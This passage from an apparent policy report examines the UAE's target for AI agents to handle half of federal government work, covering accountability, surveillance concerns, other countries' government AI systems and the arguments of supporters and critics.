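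### Would the UAE find out?

Outsiders exposed both scandals. In the Netherlands, the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families in 2017, and then two members of parliament and reporters from *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept asking questions. In Australia, people compared their debt notices online, journalists reported on them, and legal aid lawyers took the government to court.

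Most of these people would have a much harder time in the UAE. Reporters Without Borders ranked it 164th out of 180 countries for press freedom in 2025. Voters do not choose the prime minister or the Cabinet, so they cannot remove them over a scandal. Members of the Federal National Council can question ministers, but the rulers of the emirates appoint half of the members, and a limited electorate chooses the rest. Under a 2021 law on rumours and cybercrime, anyone who spreads false news online can face at least a year in prison and a fine of at least Dh100,000. People who believe the same agent wrongly refused them may therefore hesitate to post about it, and so never find out about each other.

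Foreign residents have more to lose. The accountant's right to live in the country depends on her job, and a court can order a foreigner's deportation after a criminal conviction. A formal complaint to ICP is not a crime, and workers in the UAE file many thousands of complaints against private employers every year. But if her permit has lapsed, she may not want to draw the immigration authority's attention. Her employer may find it easier to replace her than to fight the refusal. Complaint figures will therefore understate the number of mistakes, probably most of all for the poorest workers.

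People may also worry about what else the government could do with the data. An official who wants to compile a resident's travel, job, medical appointment and complaint records might now have to ask four entities, while an agent with access to all four could do it in a minute. There is no public evidence that the government uses the Agentic AI Project for surveillance, but the country's record gives some basis for the fear. In 2016, researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that somebody had tried to put spyware on the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist, and linked the attempt to the UAE government. In 2018, a court sentenced Mansoor to ten years in prison over his social media posts.

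The decree-law limits the purposes for which AI may use data, which is a start, but residents cannot check whether officials respect that limit, and the PDPL does not apply to the government. In Estonia, people can go online and see, for many of their records, which public bodies have looked at them. Mira could offer the same, with an exception for genuine investigations. The accountant might then have noticed the absence report long before her renewal.

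Supporters of the UAE's system can reply that a strong central government fixes problems quickly once it knows about them, and there is some evidence for this. In September 2019 the prime minister published a list of the five best and five worst of the 600 government service centres his staff had evaluated, and ordered the managers of the worst five replaced. Sharjah's ruler has phoned a local radio programme to resolve listeners' complaints himself. A free press does not guarantee a quick correction, since Australia's government kept Robodebt going for about three years after the first public outcry.

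But Australian ministers also had the power to stop Robodebt at any time. They were unwilling to act on bad news about a scheme that was supposed to save money. The UAE's ministers may have a similar problem, since the prime minister is assessing them on how quickly they adopt AI. A mystery shopper can see a long queue or a rude clerk, but not that an agent has matched the wrong record to an accountant.

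The UAE would therefore probably correct a known fault faster than Australia or the Netherlands did, but it is also less likely to discover faults. Better information would help, and the government could collect much of it without changing its political system. ICP could publish the number of refusals, complaints and reversals for each service, broken down by nationality. The Accountability Authority could take complaints from people who do not want to approach ICP, and keep their names from their employers.

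If ICP corrects only the accountant's file, its agent will go on refusing other people for the same reason, much as Australian officials carried on after losing at the tribunal. A well-run authority would search for every permit holder whose file contains a report with someone else's passport number, reopen those refusals without waiting for complaints, and publish how many it found and how long the search took.

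## How other countries and experts have responded

In April Sheikh Mohammed wrote on X that the 50 per cent target would make the UAE "the first government globally to operate at this scale through autonomous ...". The American economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced the text in *From the UAE* (2026). In August The Week (2026) reported only that the UAE would be first if it achieved the target.

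### Is the UAE first?

The UAE was probably the first national government to promise that AI agents would run a fixed share of its work by a deadline, but others already wanted a government built around agents. *The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from May 2025, describes how agents could change ten layers of public administration. By that October, Ukraine and Estonia were both working towards this kind of government, according to Defense One (2025). Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first vice prime minister, wanted people to get what they need from the state with a single request or voice message.

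In the same month as the UAE's announcement, the US General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, announced plans to automate a million hours of work a year, according to *Ready or Not, AI Government Is Already Here* (Ruehl, 2026). That equals about 560 full-time jobs, and the agency had cut nearly 40 per cent of its staff since October 2024. The goal is far smaller than the UAE's, but because it is measured in hours of work, the agency can't meet it by automating services that hardly anybody uses.

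The UAE cannot yet claim to be the first to operate at this scale, because it has not published the share of its work that agents do, and its known federal agents all serve government staff. Ukraine opened an agent to the public in September 2025, eighteen months before Mira is due. If agents do half of the UAE's federal work by April 2028, the UAE may well be first. The claim would mean much less under the November wording, "supported by Agentic AI", because any country that gave most of its civil servants an AI assistant could make a similar claim.

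No government has published good evidence that agents give people more accurate decisions. The World Economic Forum's readiness report has four public-sector case studies, from Ukraine, Germany and the UAE, and most of their figures measure use or time saved. Germany's Federal Employment Agency, for example, tested an agent that turns requests for software changes into tasks for developers. Its estimated saving of 150 hours a month assumes 20 requests a day at 20 minutes each. The UAE could be the first to provide such evidence if FAHR, the human resources authority, published how often its agent is wrong and how often its staff were wrong before the agent was introduced.

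### What other governments have in use

Albania's Diella is the most famous AI system in any government, but it does not yet oversee public procurement, the job that made it famous. It started as a chatbot on the government's services website in January 2025. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a cabinet minister who would do that job and make tenders "100 percent free from corruption", as Tirana Times reported. The president's decree made Rama directly responsible for Diella, so a person is still legally in charge.

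A year later Albania's economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aimed to bring AI into procurement by autumn 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. In November 2026 Rama said the government was ready to start building the new procurement system, according to the agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Diella is supposed to collect a company's documents from more than 40 public registers and help with technical specifications and bid evaluation, but people will still make the decisions.

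Rama also said that the share of procurement procedures without open competition had fallen from 31 per cent in 2012 to 2.4 per cent last year. If his figures are right, ordinary reforms achieved that before Diella had any role in tenders. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. These are allegations, but they point to a real weakness in the plan, since using an AI system that cannot be bribed does not stop anyone from bribing the people who write its instructions.

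Ukraine has gone further with less publicity. Its assistant, Diia.AI, can issue an official income certificate within minutes of a request in ordinary language. According to a case study in the World Economic Forum's report, Diia.AI has had more than 290,000 users and issued more than 7,000 certificates since its launch. With about one certificate for every 41 users, most people probably asked questions or just tried it out. The wider Diia app has over 24 million users.

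The Ukrainian government chose a good first service, because a certificate only repeats what a tax record contains and the agent has no discretion to misuse. The AI model also has no direct access to personal data, so ordinary software presumably fetches the record. The government tested the assistant with deliberate attacks and opened it on the web portal before starting to extend it to the app.

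Estonia wants people to use AI for many of their essential dealings with the state, according to Defense One, but so far its Bürokratt chatbots have mainly answered questions on agencies' websites. Since 2019 the state has automatically offered family benefits to parents when they register a birth, so they only have to accept. This resembles the proactive service that Emirati officials hope to get from agents, although fixed rules are enough to provide it.

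The evidence for Singapore is weaker. Collins (2026) writes in *The new era of public sector service is about building trust* that the country has "successfully deployed" agentic AI in its public sector, but gives no figures. Collins runs the government cloud business at Salesforce, which sells agents. In January 2026 Singapore published voluntary guidance that advises organisations to limit what their agents can access and to have people approve important actions. The UAE set its target in April and announced a law on government AI in December.

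Britain has been slower but more open about disappointing results. In 2023 its Government Digital Service let about 1,000 people try a chatbot that answered questions using information from the GOV.UK website. Nearly 70 per cent found the answers useful, but the Digital Service concluded that they were not accurate enough for a government site. In January 2026 the government chose the AI company Anthropic to help build an assistant that would guide jobseekers through public services.

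| Government | What the public can use | Degree of autonomy | Main safeguard | Published figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | Assistant on the services website, nothing yet for tenders | Helps people find services and get documents | People are to decide tenders | Helped to issue 36,600 documents by September 2025 |
| Ukraine | Diia.AI | Issues income certificates on request | The model has no direct access to personal data | 290,000 users, 7,000 certificates |
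| Estonia | Chatbots, automatic offers of family benefits | Chatbots answer questions, fixed rules prepare benefits | People can see who looked at many of their records | No error rate for agents |
| Singapore | Virtual assistants | Unclear | Voluntary guidance on agents | None in Salesforce's account |
| United Kingdom | Trials of assistants | Answers questions and guides users | Small trials before wider release | Nearly 70 per cent found answers useful in 2023 |
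| UAE (federal) | Mira, from March 2027 | Should complete requests | Decree-law on AI in federal entities | No share of work converted |

### The case for the plan

Supporters argue that much of what governments do is suitable for agents, and the most detailed evidence comes from the World Economic Forum's report. Experts scored 70 common government functions, such as issuing licences, on how much an agent could help and how hard it would be to introduce one responsibly. A function's readiness is the difference between these two scores, which both run from 1 to 4. Half of the functions scored at least 1.0, the threshold for medium or high readiness.

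The Forum's 50 per cent is a share of types of work, regardless of how many cases each type involves. It is easy to confuse with the UAE's target, especially since the Forum published the report on 24 April, the day after the Cabinet's announcement. Al Gergawi also mentioned the UAE's own 50 per cent when he welcomed the report, according to Al Jundi. The Forum's figure depends heavily on the threshold. Eight of the 35 functions scored exactly 1.0, so requiring a score above 1.0 would have reduced the share to 39 per cent, while a threshold of 0.8 would have raised it to 60 per cent.

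The report supports a gradual start more than a two-year deadline. It recommends beginning with work such as cybersecurity monitoring and public information. It ranks assessing eligibility for benefits 61st out of 70, yet visitors to Mira Lab can already try the inflation allowance, which depends on such an assessment. The report also cites a forecast by the research company Gartner that organisations will cancel over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. Supporters of the UAE's plan can fairly reply that the scores are global, and that the report predicts some functions will be easier for countries with central authority and shared systems.

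The consultancy Capgemini, which produced the report with the Forum, has a commercial interest in the subject. Capgemini's *Why is agentic AI the focus of our latest GovTech collaboration?* promotes agents to governments as a way to save time and reduce errors.

Another argument is that the UAE can carry out changes that would stall elsewhere. *The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026), a study for the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, gave the country 17.5 points out of 25 for its AI capacity and credited long-term planning, public investment and a government that can create new institutions quickly. The study came out two weeks after the April announcement but does not discuss the 50 per cent target. It is therefore evidence that the UAE can build things fast, but not that its agents will decide cases well.

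The study's scoring weights five areas equally, one of which is the government's capacity to govern AI. A country could score 5 in the other four and 1 in governance and still get 21 points, enough for the top category. The study describes countries in that category as having mature, consistently enforced governance, so the total can hide the weakness that matters most here. In the text, however, Ray and colleagues found that the UAE's speed leaves less room for public debate and independent oversight, and they recommend enforceable standards for algorithmic transparency. They also warn other countries not to treat the UAE as "a template to copy wholesale".

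Google funded the study, and the UAE embassy supports other work at the centre that produced it, according to the study's disclosures. Google Cloud became a partner in FedAI, the shared federal platform, in November (Faisal, 2026, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*). The study's criticism of Emirati oversight suggests that its funding, though a potential conflict of interest, did not dictate its conclusions.

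Axios' *UAE's big bet on AI* (2026) argues that the UAE can move quickly because the royal family controls government and business, which allows changes that "couldn't be replicated in a democracy". If so, success in the UAE would be weaker evidence than it seems that the plan could work in a democracy. Political power also has limits. The prime minister can order two ministries to share a database, but the order cannot correct the wrong birth dates in it. Manish Ranjan of the research company IDC told Computer Weekly that the UAE already had most of the computing capacity it needed, and that redesigning processes and policies would be the hardest part and take several years.

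Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at the Emirati company Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly that 50 per cent is achievable if it means services in which AI assists, particularly simple ones with many cases. He thinks problems of trust, governance and accountability still limit fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

Emirati officials add that waiting is risky. At the May retreat, AI minister Omar Al Olama said that early adopters would lead global rankings while slower governments fell further behind in capability, according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* (2026). The official account includes no evidence for this. Starting early gives officials experience that they cannot buy later. But a government that waits a year can start with a better AI model, because models are improving quickly, and can avoid other countries'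 mistakes.

Luukas Ilves, the lead author of the white paper *The Agentic State*, spoke at the same retreat. He was the Estonian government's chief information officer and now advises Ukraine's government, according to a V2 Security conference page also titled *The Agentic State*. The white paper, which describes itself as "a starting point, not a finished product", argues for autonomous decision-making in many government processes. Ilves therefore supports the general idea, but the official account of his talk records no opinion on the 50 per cent target.

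Several of these supporters work together. Manuel Kilian, who contributed to *The Agentic State*, joined an Emirati assistant minister at the launch of the World Economic Forum's report. A government technology centre in Berlin helped produce the white paper and launch the report, which recommends the white paper as further reading. Such overlap is normal in a small field, but these endorsements should not be counted as independent.

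Favorable coverage within the UAE is even less independent. An editorial in The National (2026) praised the country for adopting agents systematically across government, but the newspaper belongs to the media group of Sheikh Mansour, who oversees the project.

### The case against the plan

The most detailed criticism appeared on 29 April, six days after the announcement. Gabriela Ramos and Emilija Stojmenova Duh called the plan "reckless" in *Beware of Government by AI*, a Project Syndicate commentary reprinted by Taipei Times (2026). Ramos oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, and Stojmenova Duh was Slovenia's minister for digital transformation. Neither has an obvious financial interest in the plan.

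Their first objection is that an agent's mistake can harm thousands of people before anybody notices, while a caseworker's mistake harms one. Besides the Dutch and Australian benefit scandals, they cite Arkansas and Idaho, where software took over from nurses in deciding how much home care disabled people needed. Some people lost between 20 and 50 per cent of their care. One Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy had her care cut from 56 to 32 hours a week. A court case later revealed that the software had mishandled her condition, an error that affected hundreds of people.

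None of this software was an AI agent, and the Arkansas system was essentially a formula, so the examples are better evidence about officials who trust software too much than about agents. The commentary also leaves out that once somebody finds an error in an agent, one correction can fix it in every future case, whereas retraining a thousand caseworkers takes months.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh also argue that agents are opaque because each decision builds on the one before, so by the time harm is visible, nobody can trace its cause. That claim is too strong, since a good log often records more about an agent's decision than an official's file would. The danger in the UAE is that the people affected may never see that log.

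Critics are most convincing on incentives. They write that "speed of adoption is a vendor's metric," whereas a government owes people a duty of care. The prime minister is assessing ministers partly on speed, and the government has not explained how it will measure quality. Officials could answer this criticism by publishing each agent's error rate.

The commentary takes the April promise of AI "without human intervention" literally, which was reasonable at the time. Since then the government has launched agents that assist staff, adopted the slogan "Human leads, AI enables" and passed a law that keeps discretion with people. Officials do not seem to have replied to the commentary directly, so it is unclear whether critics influenced these changes. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh do not oppose all AI in government, and they think the UAE has the money, talent and political stability to build a system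 that helps officials make decisions instead of replacing them.

The Decoder's *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents* raised the related concern that outside scrutiny would be weak, since the UAE is not a democracy and restricts its press. The December law does not resolve this concern, because it leaves federal entities to manage most of their own risks.

### The OECD's "hazard" label

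The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. The OECD's *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* classifies the plan as an "AI hazard", meaning an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. The monitor uses "incident" for events in which an AI system has contributed to harm.

An AI model wrote the reasoning behind the label from news articles, so the label is not an expert judgment. According to this reasoning, the plan involves AI systems and no actual harm has been reported, but mistakes or misuse at this scale could plausibly violate people's rights or disrupt services. The page carries a warning not to present its contents as the official view of the OECD or its members.

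The classification also doesn't estimate how likely or serious the harm would be. Almost any plan to let AI make government decisions would qualify, however good or bad its safeguards. The articles it is based on all date from the day of the announcement, and one has a headline about AI agents running Dubai, which confuses the emirate with the federal government. The classification is therefore weak evidence against the plan. It would be much more informative if the monitor recorded an actual incident involving a federal AI agent.

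### Whether anybody has copied the target

By early December 2026 there was no clear public example of another country adopting the 50 per cent target or citing it as a reason for its own policy. Others may still have followed it, since governments often borrow ideas without giving credit. Ukraine and Estonia are unlikely to have copied the UAE because they started first. Dubai's programmes are not foreign imitation either, because Dubai's ruler is the prime minister who announced the federal target.

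Both sides expect other governments to imitate the UAE. Ranjan thinks other Gulf states will probably feel pressure to match it. He says the UAE is replacing digital maturity with readiness for agents as the regional benchmark. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh fear the same pressure, because the UAE presents itself as a digital model for the world. Sheikh Mohammed told the May retreat that the project would be "a model that will inspire the world".

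The UAE could also spread the idea through its "government experience exchange" programme, which shares its administrative methods with other countries. Mohamed bin Taliah, who heads the project's services track, is the assistant minister for that programme. A partner government might therefore adopt a similar target before anyone knows whether the UAE's plan worked. The clearest sign that the idea had spread would be another government promising to use agents for a fixed percentage of its services by a fixed date. A new chatbot or a general AI strategy would be weak evidence, since many countries were already planning those.

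### The reaction to the November strategy

The strategy and FedAI attracted less debate than the April announcement. Much of the coverage, such as The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026), repeated official statements. Outside the country, attention turned to suppliers. Faisal wrote that the UAE had signed up "17 of the world's biggest technology companies", although one of them, Arabic.AI, is much smaller than Microsoft or Google.

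No prominent critic or supporter appears to have published a detailed assessment of the strategy in its first two weeks, so the most important change since April remains largely unexamined abroad. Critics attacked a plan for agents that decide alone, but the strategy would accept agents that only support officials. This change makes the plan less dangerous than Ramos and Stojmenova Duh feared, and the claim to be first in the world less impressive.
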